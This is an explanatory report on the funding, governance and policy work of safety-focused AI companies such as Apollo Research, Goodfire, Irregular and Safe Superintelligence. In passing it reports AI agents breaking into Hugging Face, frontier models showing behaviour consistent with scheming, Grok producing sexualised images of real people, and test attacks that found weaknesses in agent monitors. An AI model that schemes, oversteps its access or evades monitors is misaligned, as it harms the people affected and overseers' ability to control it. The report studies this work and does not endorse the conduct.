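# Commercial and policy strategies of safety-focused AI companies

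## What is a safety-focused AI company, and what are its two kinds of work?

A safety-focused AI company is a for-profit company whose stated founding purpose is to reduce risks from artificial intelligence. The risks range from ordinary failures, such as a coding assistant that deletes a customer's files, to the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. The better-known companies were founded in 2021 or later. They sell tests, software or research to businesses, often to the developers whose models their founders worry about. Many of those founders also try to influence government policy on AI. Combining the business with policy work, in one organisation or in closely linked ones, is a dual-track strategy.

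Because the definition depends on stated purpose, a company can qualify by claiming the right purpose on its website. This problem has no clean solution, since outsiders cannot observe a company's purpose directly. The definition still separates these companies from several other groups that do similar work.

### What falls outside the definition

METR, a non-profit research organization in Berkeley, California, does similar work to some safety-focused companies. Its staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. But METR is funded by donations, and nobody can buy a stake in it or profit from its sale.

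A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its safety researchers may care about the same risks as a safety-focused company, but the business still exists to build and sell powerful models, and its executives decide when to release them. A company's legal form doesn't settle which kind of company it is. OpenAI is still a frontier developer even though, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), its for-profit arm must now advance its stated mission and consider the interests of all stakeholders, and a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. Anthropic is both a safety-focused company and a frontier developer, because its founders left OpenAI and set up a company with safety as its stated reason for existing, and it now trains some of the most capable models in the world.

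Safety-focused companies are harder to distinguish from ordinary security and compliance vendors, which sell firewalls, privacy audits or software for showing a regulator that a business has followed the rules. Apollo Research, which began in London in 2023 as a tester of AI models, now also offers Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents (programs that write and run code with little supervision) and catches dangerous behaviour. A bank's IT department might buy Watcher for the same reasons it buys antivirus software. Apollo's managers say the difference is how they choose what to build. When Apollo Research (2026) announced its product arm, it described "AGI safety products" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work a person can) and said it picks problems whose solutions it expects to carry over to far more capable systems. An ordinary vendor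 has little reason to apply such a rule. Only Apollo's later products can show whether it keeps to the rule once customers start asking for other things.

### The main types of company

Apollo Research is the standard example of a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests or audits the developer's models or practices. It specialises in evaluating AI systems for scheming, in which a system covertly pursues aims that its makers did not intend. The company reports in *About Apollo* that it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and ran evaluations for what it calls "all major labs" in 2025.

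Security testers look for ways to make a model misbehave, or for harm that an attacker could do with its help. Gray Swan, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, runs public contests with prizes for tricking AI models into breaking their rules, and sells testing and protective software to companies that use AI. Irregular, called Pattern Labs until 2025, places models in simulated computer networks to find out whether they can carry out cyberattacks. Security testers overlap with evaluators, since both test models for pay. Roughly, Apollo's researchers are mainly interested in what a model might do on its own, while security testers are mainly interested in what a hostile person might do to it or with it.

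Goodfire, a San Francisco company, builds tools for inspecting and altering what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer. The study of these inner workings is called interpretability. Customers might use the tools to make a model more accurate or easier to steer. The safety argument is that people who can see how a model reaches its answers have a better chance of noticing when something has gone wrong.

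A few companies have tried to build a different kind of AI. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour launched Conjecture in London in 2022 with venture funding. In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) called a for-profit company with products on the market the best option it had considered. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the usual route to powerful AI as training one very large model, tuning it to be as general as possible, building agents on top of it and giving them open access to tools. In Conjecture's alternative, Cognitive Emulation, engineers break a piece of human reasoning into explicit steps and build the most specific module that can do each one. They use large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) sparingly, and a person can read and correct the whole chain of steps.

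Conjecture's staff intended such systems to be weaker than superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. They hoped that a system whose every step people can follow would be less likely to pursue aims of its own, leaving misuse by people as the main risk. The 2023 text sets out design rules but reports no test results. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down.

Safe Superintelligence took nearly the opposite commercial approach. Ilya Sutskever started the company after he left OpenAI in 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *After AI, Mind Reading Is The Next Big Thing For Silicon Valley*. At the launch, its founders announced that they would make a single product, a safe superintelligence, and release nothing before it. Under this plan, the company had investors but, by design, no customers. A safety-focused company therefore doesn't have to run a dual-track strategy.

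### Shares, boards and public benefit corporations

Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. A venture capital fund buys equity in young companies, expecting most of them to do poorly and a few to grow enough to make up for the losses. The fund usually gets its money back only when someone buys the company or its shares start trading on a stock exchange, so the fund's managers have a reason to push for fast growth. Some investors in this field are mission-aligned, meaning they say they aim to reduce AI risk as well as earn a financial return.

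Shares normally carry votes, which shareholders use to elect a board of directors. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Voting control means holding enough votes to choose the board, and shareholders can have it without owning most of the company. At Luthien, a small start-up whose founders have published the terms of its new legal structure, the founders' shares carry seven votes each. If every other share carries one vote, founders who own a fraction *f* of the shares cast 7*f* votes against 1 − *f* for everyone else, so they can choose the board as long as *f* is larger than one eighth.

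Founders can also give some power to an outsider. Apollo has reserved one of its three current board seats, and a future sixth seat, for "mission directors". These directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and they may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Luthien's charter provides for a comparable director, but the founders have put off the appointment and set no deadline for it, so for now the company relies on the founders' votes.

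Voting power is only part of control over a company. The legal scholar Gad Weiss points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that whoever supplies a start-up's money, computing power or know-how has leverage even over directors who do not formally answer to them. A well-meaning outside director may give in to a supplier if the company would otherwise fail. Weiss draws his argument mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which need enormous amounts of computing power, so it applies less strongly to a firm of a few dozen people that tests other companies' models. But such a firm depends on developers for access to their models.

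A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Apollo, Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are all PBCs. In Delaware, where most American start-ups incorporate, shareholders can sue directors for failing to weigh the two, but members of the public cannot. Shareholders suing a private company must together hold at least 2 per cent of its shares. Weiss doubts that the form adds much, because directors of an ordinary company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly present it as good for the company's long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them. If he is right, PBC status makes it somewhat clearer that directors may put safety first but does little to make them do so.

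### Charities, lobbying and advice

Non-profit organisations do much of the policy work on AI, and US tax law limits the political activity of some types more than others. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can receive tax-deductible donations, but it may not support candidates for office and may do only modest lobbying. Charities that choose to follow a fixed formula may spend up to 20 per cent of their first $500,000 of qualifying annual expenditure on lobbying, plus a falling percentage of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose, but its donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. Campaigners often run one of each. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy charity in San Francisco, has a sister organisation for political work, the Center for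 AI Safety Action Fund.

A project without charitable status can work under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that holds the project's funds and provides its legal status. The sponsor usually keeps a percentage of the money and is legally responsible for how the project uses it. Any lobbying by the project counts towards the sponsor's limit. Apollo worked under a fiscal sponsor until it became a public benefit corporation in January 2026.

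Lobbying is contact with officials intended to influence a law or rule. Technical advice is help with facts and methods, such as explaining how a test works or what a result implies. The same sentence about a model's ability to hide its aims can serve either purpose, and US law separates the two more by procedure than by content. Testimony to a congressional committee does not count as a lobbying contact under the federal disclosure rules, and technical advice that a charity gives in reply to a committee's written request does not count toward its lobbying limit. Britain's statutory register is narrower. It covers consultants who lobby ministers and senior officials for paying clients, but companies that lobby on their own behalf do not have to sign it, so it does not show most of what a London company such as Apollo does in Westminster.

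A conflict of interest is a situation in which someone's financial or other stake could bias a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, co-founded Gray Swan and remains its senior adviser. Since 2024 he has also sat on OpenAI's board and chaired its safety and security committee. The overlap matters even without evidence that he has favoured either company, because outsiders have to decide how far to trust the committee's conclusions. Excluding everyone with a stake also has drawbacks. The field is small, and many of the people who understand the tests own part of a company that sells them. Weiss distinguishes directors who neglect a danger because their interests lie elsewhere from directors who fail to recognise it. Disinterested outsiders know less about the product, so they are more prone to the second failure.

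### How companies combine business and policy

In the simplest arrangement, one company does both kinds of work. Apollo's leadership includes a chief executive responsible for monitoring and products, and a chief governance officer, Charlotte Stix. By its own account, the company gave policy recommendations to the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and engaged with the EU AI Office and the US Congress in 2024. It now advises governments on how people might lose control of AI systems while it develops its monitoring software. Apollo's funding is partly separate, since it raised venture investment to build the product and philanthropy still pays for some of the governance and research work. But the same managers run both, so legislators who hear from Apollo are hearing from a company that also has a commercial interest.

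Other founders pair a company with an advocacy group, a non-profit body that campaigns for laws or policies. Conjecture had such a link with ControlAI, which Leahy advised while he ran Conjecture. He became ControlAI's US director in 2026. On its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, which goes well beyond what most vendors would ask of their own industry. A separate organisation can take donations and speak more bluntly than a company with customers to keep, but the connection is harder for outsiders to see unless both sides disclose it.

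Sometimes a company and a policy group are linked only by a person. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose sister fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He also held a stake in Gray Swan, a company that critics said could gain from such duties, and in July 2024 he announced that he would give up the stake. These arrangements overlap. Leahy, for example, is a founder active in both commercial and policy work, and his company also has a linked policy group.

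The two kinds of work can help each other. People who test models for a living learn things that officials need to know, often before anyone has published them. Paying customers are also some evidence that a company's methods work, which helps its credibility with officials, and sales can pay policy staff when grants run out. Policy influence can help the business in return, since a law that requires testing creates buyers for tests. That last benefit is also the main source of suspicion. A founder may sincerely come to believe that the best rule is one that requires her product, and officials who notice this may discount her good advice along with the bad. Developers may also hesitate to give confidential access to a company whose staff campaign against them. The two kinds of work also compete for time, because in a company of twenty people the person who briefs ministers is often the person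 who should be closing a sale or checking an experiment.

In a post of 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposed embedded evaluators, who are third-party evaluators with lasting, employee-like access inside a developer, and published principles for their work the next day. Apollo is also one of the few organisations in a position to supply these evaluators, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal. That interest is a reason to see whether people with nothing to sell reach the same conclusion, but it does not affect the strength of the technical argument about timing, which other researchers can check against the record of the incident.

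## Why found a company instead of a charity to work on AI safety?

A charity can test AI models, publish its findings and charge for its services, but it cannot sell shares in itself. Most of the argument for founding a company rests on that legal difference. Non-profits still outnumber companies in AI safety. Apollo and Luthien both published their reasons when they switched from non-profit to company.

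### The case for companies

Investors will fund an organisation for years before it earns anything, provided they think it could become large. They also have far more money than the donors who care about AI risk. *AI Safety Needs Startups* (Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes, 2026) puts venture investment in AI at about $190 billion for 2025. It also notes that a start-up called Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in one round, roughly what some of the largest AI safety funders give away in a year. Apollo, by contrast, began in 2023 with a gap of $1.4 million in its first-year budget. The $190 billion went to AI companies of every kind, so it indicates how much money investors have, not how much they would put into safety. Mawby and Landes also aren't neutral, since Mawby was building a safety company when they wrote and Landes had helped to start a programme for founders.

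Charitable funding for AI safety also comes from few donors. Singla (2026), in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit*, gives the example of the FTX Future Fund, which granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months of 2022 and then ended when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, collapsed. But the fund failed because a company failed, so the example illustrates the risk of depending on a business as much as the risk of depending on charity. Mawby and Landes reply to this sort of worry that a company can turn to other investors when one loses interest, which is true unless investors all lose interest in AI at once.

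In *Don't default to nonprofit*, an essay for the donation platform Manifund, Carol N and Austin (2026) expect philanthropic funding for AI safety to grow about a hundredfold, largely from fortunes made at Anthropic and OpenAI. They doubt that the field can find a hundred times as many trusted grantmakers. A company that sells something useful can grow without waiting for a grant. It can also offer shares to the engineers it wants to hire, which a charity can't.

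Customers give feedback sooner than donors do. Carol N and Austin say that charities typically go three to twelve months between fundraising rounds, after which donors have to guess what would help people in future. A customer who finds a product useless can stop paying within days. Manifund takes a 5 per cent fee on donations through its platform so that its income depends on people finding it useful. But Manifund is a charity, so while feedback is a good reason to charge customers, it doesn't by itself favour a company over a charity that has them.

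Founders who succeed can also fund more safety work. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, became one of the field's main donors with money he made in business. Austin would like more founders in that position, because someone who has sold a company has some experience of running one and can fund the next project without first persuading a grantmaker.

Singla argues that companies rarely buy safety out of conscience. They buy it once lawsuits, fines or nervous investors have made the lack of it expensive, as happened in computer security, where costly break-ins created the market that firms such as CrowdStrike now serve. In one of Singla's examples, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began late in 2025 to produce sexualised images of real people at users' request, including about 1.8 million of women in nine days. xAI did not restrict the image tool to paying subscribers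 until California's attorney general had opened an investigation. All of Singla's examples are of companies that acted late, so they can't show how often companies act early. But they suggest that courts and regulators create a good part of the demand for safety, which would give anyone selling it a reason to care about policy.

### Objections and replies

Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, tells founders to try a non-profit first. In *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, she argues that donors to a safety charity usually want the same thing as its founders, so pleasing them distorts the work only to the extent that the donors' judgement is wrong. Customers want their own problems solved now, so a company may get a lot of money and use it to go quickly in the wrong direction. She would recommend a company only to founders whose research is expensive and whose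 few possible funders have already turned them down.

Dave Orr, who had worked with non-profits for years, replied that most new ones change nothing, and he suspected that slow feedback was a large part of the reason. Woods answered that customers can tell a company whether it has solved their immediate problem, but not whether it has helped prevent an AI catastrophe. Orr then gave the example of a good test for whether AI agents can act on their own. The test achieves nothing if no developer adopts it, so a sale is a sign of progress. Woods accepted that profit and benefit are more closely aligned in some businesses than in others. She still thought it quite likely that such tests would miss the dangers that matter, and that the typical safety company would slightly raise the risk of catastrophe, while the typical charity would merely fail.

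Neither of them had data, so both claims about the typical outcome are guesses. Orr's argument works best where the customer's use of the product is itself the benefit, as with a monitor that stops a coding agent from wiping a database, and less well for dangers that no customer has met yet. A founder of Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, conceded that most of these problems lie in the future but expected people to pay once they began to feel them. That seems right for harms that start small, but if the first serious case is also the worst, demand will come too late to prevent it.

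Investors can also pull a company towards profit. In a comment quoted by Singla, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote that each step in that direction is "very easy to rationalize" at the time. An evaluator might set out to test the few most capable models, then find many more customers who want tests of ordinary ones. Taking their money looks sensible because it keeps the company alive. After a few such decisions, some investors have only ever backed the product, some staff only want to ship it, and going back is hard. Hobbhahn thought profitable safety work was possible with funders who really shared the aim. When Apollo announced its investors in January 2026, it said they understood and supported its mission.

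## Who invests in these companies, and what control do investors gain?

Apollo's first funding was a grant, which gave the donor no shares. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy, for years the biggest donor to AI safety work, recommended $1,535,480 for Apollo's start-up costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. The grant went towards research on testing whether AI models are safe and whether they deceive people, and Apollo also planned some work on AI governance. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $2,178,700 for general support.

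A grantmaker has no vote on who runs the organisation and gets nothing if somebody buys it. It expects an account of what its money achieved, and it has influence mainly by deciding whether to give again. This decision can matter as much as a vote when one donor funds most of the budget.

When a grant-funded project becomes a company, shareholders own work that donors paid for. To address this, Apollo Research hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the new company bought it from the non-profit at the assessed price. Apollo did not publish the price. It also said that it had been open with foundations since 2023 about a possible conversion, and that the non-profit would spend its remaining funds on its mission, for example on building up the field of evaluations. Even a fair price covers only what the research was worth on the day of the sale. If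 Apollo becomes very valuable, the later gain will go to its shareholders, though donors who wanted the research done may not mind.

### Mission-aligned funds

Apollo first announced a sale of shares in January 2026, when it held a seed round, a start-up's first sizeable share sale. The early-stage venture firm 50Y led the round, which normally means negotiating the price and terms that the other investors then accept. Nine more investors joined: Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors offered more than it wanted to take. It didn't disclose how much it raised or what percentage of the company it sold, so outsiders can't work out how much of Apollo its founders still own.

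The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) describes Macroscopic Ventures, one of the funds in that list that aim to make AI safer, as a Swiss non-profit that makes grants and also invests for profit. It was founded in 2019 and was formerly called Polaris Ventures. Because it has no owners to pay, it can put any profit on its Apollo shares back into its charitable work, which gives it some freedom to accept a low return.

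Juniper Ventures works more like an ordinary venture fund. It raised its first fund in 2024 and invests in AI assurance, the tools and services for checking that AI systems behave as they should. Such funds usually promise to return their backers' money within about ten years.

DNV, a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies ships and energy installations, among other things, invested in Juniper's second fund through its venture arm. The venture arm's director, Kaare Helle, called AI assurance "no longer optional" if people are to use AI safely where failures are dangerous. DNV already sells other kinds of assurance, so it has business reasons to want to expand into AI assurance. Even if Juniper cares about AI risk, it may still have to answer to investors who want a return.

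A mission-aligned investor often holds the same type of shares as everyone else in the round. It may be more willing than other investors to let a founder turn down profitable work that doesn't help with safety, but holding the shares doesn't oblige it to. Unless the contract says otherwise, it may also be able to sell its shares to someone less sympathetic.

### General venture capital

Most venture firms treat safety as one market among many, but they can quickly come to dominate a safety company's funding, as they did at Goodfire, the interpretability company. Business Wire's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box* lists Lightspeed Venture Partners as the lead investor in the company's $7 million seed round in 2024, with the mission-aligned Juniper Ventures and Mythos Ventures among the smaller participants. Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025)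 reports that Menlo Ventures led the $50 million round in April 2025 and that Anthropic also invested.

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced the latest round in February 2026, a Series B of $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, led by B Capital. Juniper took part again, and Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026) names Salesforce Ventures, DFJ Growth and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as new investors. The investors in that round bought 12 per cent of the company if the valuation includes the new money, or a little under 11 per cent if it doesn't. Goodfire has raised $207 million in the three rounds, each led by a general venture firm.

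Investors' public reasons for investing are mostly commercial. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures said Goodfire would help businesses understand and control their AI systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to the safety argument, calling this kind of research "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. But Anthropic could also use Goodfire's tools on its own models, so it is investing partly as a possible customer.

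Irregular, which tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, has grown in value even faster. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding, led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Irregular, describes the total as seed and Series A funding together. Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m* lists Swish Ventures and the chief executive of the security company Wiz among the other investors, and reports that Irregular had "millions of dollars in annual revenue". *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) cites a source close to the deal who put the valuation at $450 million. If "millions" means less than ten million, investors valued the company at more than 45 times its yearly sales, a price based on expected growth.

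A year later, Irregular's valuation had apparently more than tripled. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported in September that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks would lead the new round. Irregular did not comment, and the deal was not final, so the valuation could change. At the time, the newspaper wrote, Irregular was "at the center of hacking allegations against its customers", who include OpenAI and Anthropic. Such incidents could damage a testing company or bring it more work, and the reported valuation suggests that investors expect more work.

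In *Partnering with Irregular*, Sequoia Capital cites the company's unusual access to AI developers as a reason to invest and calls the company "an indispensable partner in the race toward AGI". A mission-aligned fund might value the same access because it could slow that race or make it less dangerous. Both investors could therefore want Irregular to win more contracts with developers, but disagree sharply if its founders concluded that a developer should stop.

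A venture fund's few successes must be very large. If a $500 million fund owns 10 per cent of a company when the company is sold, the price must be $5 billion for that sale alone to return the fund's money. A testing company with twenty staff, loyal customers and a small annual profit might achieve everything its founders hoped for on safety and still disappoint its venture investors. This need for large returns is one source of the pull towards profit that Hobbhahn described, and Conjecture's founders accepted it when they launched with venture money.

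Adekoya (2025) reviewed academic studies and industry sources on four large US venture firms, including Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, and contrasted the firms' support for safety-oriented companies with evidence of pressure for profit. These sources contain little information about what investors ask for in private, and the full terms of the deals described here are not public.

### Safe Superintelligence

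Investors valued Safe Superintelligence (SSI) at $5 billion in September 2024, a few months after its launch. Fortune (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported in February 2025 that SSI had no revenue and was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion, including $500 million from Greenoaks. By April the valuation was $32 billion, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

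Investors in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) were betting largely on Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says the company had about 20 employees at the time. Sutskever had told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb", but had not said publicly what it was. James Cham, a venture investor who had not put money into SSI, called it "super-high risk" but could see the appeal of backing someone who might change the world. At a valuation of $30 billion, Greenoaks's $500 million would buy less than 2 per cent of SSI. The company would have to be worth at least $300 billion for Greenoaks to make ten times its money.

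Some of SSI's investors also sell it AI chips or access to them. In the week that Reuters reported Alphabet's investment, Alphabet's cloud business announced a deal to give SSI access to its AI chips. In July 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, took a substantial stake. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

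In August, the Hebrew article *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* in Globes put Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion, much of which would probably return to Nvidia when SSI bought its processors. It put the total SSI had raised at $7 billion. Since SSI had already raised about $3 billion, Nvidia's part may be closer to $4 billion. The most recent valuation in the article was still $32 billion. Weiss's point about suppliers applies here, because an investor that also provides the chips can withhold chips as well as money.

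Globes also reported that several investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides is one of them, said that SSI meant to release its first language model by the end of August 2026. The founders had originally promised to release nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. This is at best suggestive evidence that investors influenced the decision, because the newspaper presented the pressure as an estimate and Sutskever may have changed his mind for his own reasons. But investors would be expected to ask for a release when a company has shown them nothing for two years.

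### Votes, vetoes and the next round

Suppose the founders of a hypothetical start-up own all of it. The company sells new shares in three rounds, and the buyers get 20 per cent of the enlarged company in the first round and 25 per cent in each of the next two. Each sale shrinks everyone else's holding in proportion, which investors call dilution. The founders' holding falls from 100 per cent to 80, then to 60 (three quarters of 80), then to 45 (three quarters of 60).

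| Stage | Founders' holding | Founders' votes at one per share | Founders' votes at ten per founder share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sale | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After the first round | 80% | 80% | 98% |
| After the second round | 60% | 60% | 94% |
| After the third round | 45% | 45% | 89% |

With one vote per share, the founders lose their majority in the third round. If their shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, they have 10 × 45 = 450 votes for every 55 that the others hold, or about 89 per cent of the total. They would then lose their majority only in the sixth further sale of 25 per cent.

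Real founders usually fare somewhat worse than this. Start-ups set shares aside for staff, which dilutes the founders further. Extra votes also normally disappear when a founder sells the shares that carry them. Founders vote as one bloc only while they agree. SSI had three founders in 2024, and one, Daniel Gross, has since left for Meta.

Investors can also veto some decisions by founders who hold ten votes per share. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares. Unlike the founders' ordinary shares, these usually carry the right to approve or reject certain decisions in a separate vote, often including selling the company, changing its charter and issuing new shares that rank above the existing ones. The founders' 89 per cent doesn't count in that vote, so the investors could block a charter change that permanently barred the company from some profitable but risky kind of work.

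An investor with only a veto can block decisions but cannot order the company to launch a product. Investors may have other rights, and a lead investor often gets a board seat, which also lets it see the accounts. A veto could also serve safety if a mission-aligned investor obtained one over any change to the company's stated purpose.

Preferred shares usually also come with a right to be paid first. Suppose the three rounds in the example raised $2 million, $8 million and $25 million, and investors can take back what they put in before anyone else is paid. If a buyer offers $40 million for the company, the investors take back their $35 million, which is more than their 55 per cent of the shares would have brought them. The founders own 45 per cent but get $5 million, one eighth of the price. At $400 million, the investors would do better to give up that right and take their percentage, and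 the founders would get $180 million. After several rounds, founders too have a strong financial reason to hold out for a large sale, even if a modest one to a responsible buyer would be better for safety.

The need for another round gives investors influence even without a veto. If the company in the example has just raised $25 million and spends $1.5 million a month, its money will last less than 17 months. Raising a round can take half a year, so the founders have to start looking for new investors within the first year. A new investor can insist that the founders give up their ten votes per share. They can refuse if they have another offer or enough income from customers. Otherwise they may be unable to pay their staff without giving up voting control.

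Existing investors can help or hurt a new funding round. New investors want to know whether the people who know the company best are buying more, and a refusal can scare them off. Founders know this long before the round begins, so they may drop a research project or tone down a public statement without being asked, because they can guess how it would look in a pitch. Outsiders would not see this influence in a vote, a veto or the board minutes.

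Investors can also put this pressure on a dual-track company's policy work. A venture firm may own shares in several AI developers as well as in the company that tests them. If the testing company campaigns for strict rules, the firm could gain on that holding and lose on the others. It is hard to find out whether the firm then pressures the founders, since it can do so by phone. Some companies adopt safeguards against investor pressure, such as Apollo's mission directors.

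### Is there enough mission-aligned money for later rounds?

S&P Global (2026) counted more than $200 billion of investment in AI companies in 2025. This was half of all funding for technology companies and slightly more than Mawby and Landes's figure. Much less goes to safety, and the amount depends on what one counts.

New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* lists 33 deals worth more than $817 million from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. It includes companies whose products address AI risks, but leaves out general cybersecurity, compliance and content moderation unless a product was designed for the behaviour of AI models or for threats specific to AI. The five-quarter total is about 0.4 per cent of what S&P Global counted for 2025 alone.

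This dataset is useful only as a rough guide. New Market Pitch sells market reports, so it benefits if the market looks active. Its list includes companies such as Singulr AI, which helps large businesses detect unauthorized use of AI tools by their staff but isn't safety-focused in the sense used here. The total also can't include SSI, whose round of about $2 billion in spring 2025 was more than twice the size of all 33 deals combined. Goodfire's two latest rounds and Irregular's $80 million add up to $280 million. If the list contains them, two companies received about a third of the money.

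A companion page, New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*, puts both the average and the median round (the middle deal by size) at about $18 million in 2024. In 2025 the average rose to about $25 million while the median fell to $9 million, so a few large deals raised the average while the typical deal shrank. For early 2026 the page gives an average of $49 million and a median of $30 million, and it reports a shift from first rounds to later ones. The 33 deals on the first page average about $25 million, which is too low to include much larger deals in early 2026, so the two pages probably cover different sets of deals. The growth in round size is believable, since Goodfire's rounds grew from $7 million to $150 million in under two years.

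Mission-aligned funds are small compared with such rounds. Longterm Wiki's *Lionheart Ventures* puts the first fund of Lionheart, a firm that invests in AI safety and mental health and owns shares in Anthropic, at $25 million. An investor that owned 5 per cent of Goodfire before its Series B would have needed to buy 5 per cent of the new shares to avoid dilution, at a cost of $7.5 million, or 30 per cent of a $25 million fund. A fund of that size could not have led the round.

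Charitable money is growing faster. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that in 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is more than doubling its donations and Macroscopic is more than tripling its own. The OpenAI Foundation is also about to become a large donor. The bulletin found that the other big funders had all been in the field for a long time and that AI's growing prominence had brought in few new ones. Most of this money will be given as grants. Macroscopic can also buy shares, but helping a company through a $150 million round would take a sum that could instead pay for dozens of research projects.

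Sympathetic investors can probably fill most seed rounds, at least for a company with Apollo's reputation. From the Series A onwards, a company that wants to grow quickly will mostly depend on general venture firms, and its founders have more room to insist on special terms before that point. A company that needs less money, such as one that sells its staff's time to a few large customers, may never require a Series B, though it then depends on those customers instead. People made rich by Anthropic and OpenAI could also reduce companies' dependence on general venture firms, if they invest in companies as well as giving to charities.

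General investors can change their minds too. In November 2026 OpenAI closed $11 billion of a round in which it had hoped to raise up to $30 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of the $1.5 trillion it had first sought. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reported that sentiment towards AI companies had cooled over the previous month. OpenAI can absorb the shortfall, but a small safety company that runs short of money at such a time may have to accept whatever terms it can get, because the mission-aligned funds are too small to fund more than a few.

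## Who buys safety products and evaluations?

Safety-focused companies sell to frontier developers, other businesses that use AI, and governments. A company with enough paying customers can turn down investors' terms. Few of these companies publish prices or revenue, so outsiders must infer their finances from funding appeals, prize money and investors' remarks.

### Frontier developers

Before releasing a model, a frontier developer may ask an outside company to test how it behaves. The developer often summarises the findings in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks. One such company, Apollo Research, looks for signs of scheming, with tests that range from quick spot checks to scenarios designed to seem fully real (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). Late in 2025, it was hiring an engineer to run these rounds of testing every couple of weeks.

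Other testers take the role of attackers. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired Irregular to find out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud, and to recommend ways to prevent this. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan runs private contests for developers. The company vets the contestants, who sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack a model without its usual safeguards.

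Developers also want tests of the software that watches their AI agents. By July 2026 Apollo had run test attacks on Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether the coding agent Claude Code may take its next action. In September Apollo tested OpenAI's equivalent, Codex auto-review, in the same way and found weaknesses that it is now helping OpenAI fix, according to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*.

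Some of the work is closer to joint research. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo jointly built tests for scheming and found behaviour consistent with it in frontier models under controlled conditions. They then stress-tested an early method for reducing it. Apollo could hardly have done this last part alone, since only a developer can change how it trains its own frontier models.

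The most ambitious service so far began as a pilot in November 2026, when Apollo Research announced that six of its evaluators would spend four months examining how OpenAI trains, tests and internally uses its models, and would publish reports. If all six work full time, that is two person-years of work for one customer.

Developers can do much of this themselves. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had about 15 researchers in September 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and tested the company's models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and autonomous action. An internal team knows the models better and doesn't need a contract to see confidential material. An outside company can add expertise the developer lacks or, in Gray Swan's case, thousands of people trying to break the model at once. It also gives the public a second opinion, though the developer's payment affects how much the public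 can rely on it.

Apollo Research generally asks for "fair market value" for its work, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any fee that depends on the result and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. But the market value of a scheming evaluation is hard to determine, because few companies buy or sell them and the contracts are private.

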